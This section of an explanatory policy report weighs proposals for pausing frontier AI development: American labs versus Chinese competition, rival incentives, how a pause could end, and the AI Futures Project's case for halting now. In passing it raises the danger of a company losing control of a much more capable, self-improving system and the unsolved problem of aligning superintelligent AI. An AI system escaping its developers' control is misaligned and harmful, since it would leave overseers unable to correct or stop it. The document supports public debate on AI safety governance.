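### Outsiders, China and the end of a pause

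A pause loses much of its value if capable developers stay outside it. All six companies in the White House accord are American. In AISI's July tests, the best downloadable model was about four months behind Claude on narrow hacking tasks. If that gap held, an American pause of more than four months would do little to keep new hacking abilities from attackers. It could still reduce the danger of a company losing control of a much more capable system, because fewer companies would be trying to build one.

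Domestic rivals also have reasons to continue. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap one day before Amodei asked Congress to limit it. Anthropic and its sceptics agree that careful companies cannot solve this problem if they stop on their own. Tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that none could be confident the others would follow.

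Amodei rejects a full pause partly because of competition from authoritarian states, but he thinks the United States can accept some delay. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the country has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills to tighten controls on AI chips.

A longer lead allows a longer pause. If the United States were nine months ahead of China, it could pause for six months and still be ahead, but it could not do so twice. Amodei's plan depends on both the lead and China's cooperation. The chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they might also make China less willing to cooperate.

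A pause might also be hard to end. Alaga and Schuett would let work resume when a model meets "certain safety thresholds", but nobody has a reliable test that shows an advanced model is safe. Without one, companies that are losing money would press for an early end, and cautious governments could refuse to end the pause at all. A company with a finished model waiting for release would gain most from resuming, so it might judge the evidence more favourably than a company that was behind and wanted more time. An agreed end date would avoid the argument, but the pause might then end before anyone had fixed the problem that caused it.

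### The case for stopping now

Some critics think Amodei's approach is much too slow. Häggström wants the driver in his fog comparison to stop the car, because he does not think slowing down is safe when nobody knows where the edge is.

In a more detailed plan from the AI Futures Project, Lifland writes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China's progress.

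The group proposes this plan because it does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. If they need many years, no American lead over China is long enough, so a purely domestic slowdown cannot make the risk very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he says much less about an international deal. If he is right about the science, waiting periods and better safeguards might be enough.

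A halt required by law would also avoid several problems with a voluntary one. It would bind every company in the country and largely remove the antitrust risk, and it could give inspectors legal powers. The inspectors would not have to decide whether each new model was safe enough to continue. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggested that domestic regulation might have to come before an international agreement.

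The weakest part of the plan is its assumption that a pause would make China more willing to negotiate. China might instead use the time to catch up. The plan limits this danger by letting American companies resume if talks fail. But to recognize that failure in time, the United States would again need good information about China's chips and research. Supporters can reply that the alternative also relies on an untested assumption, that companies will solve alignment while building more capable models.

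Political changes in the United States may give these proposals a better chance in 2027. Lotz reported on 30 November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI development were growing.
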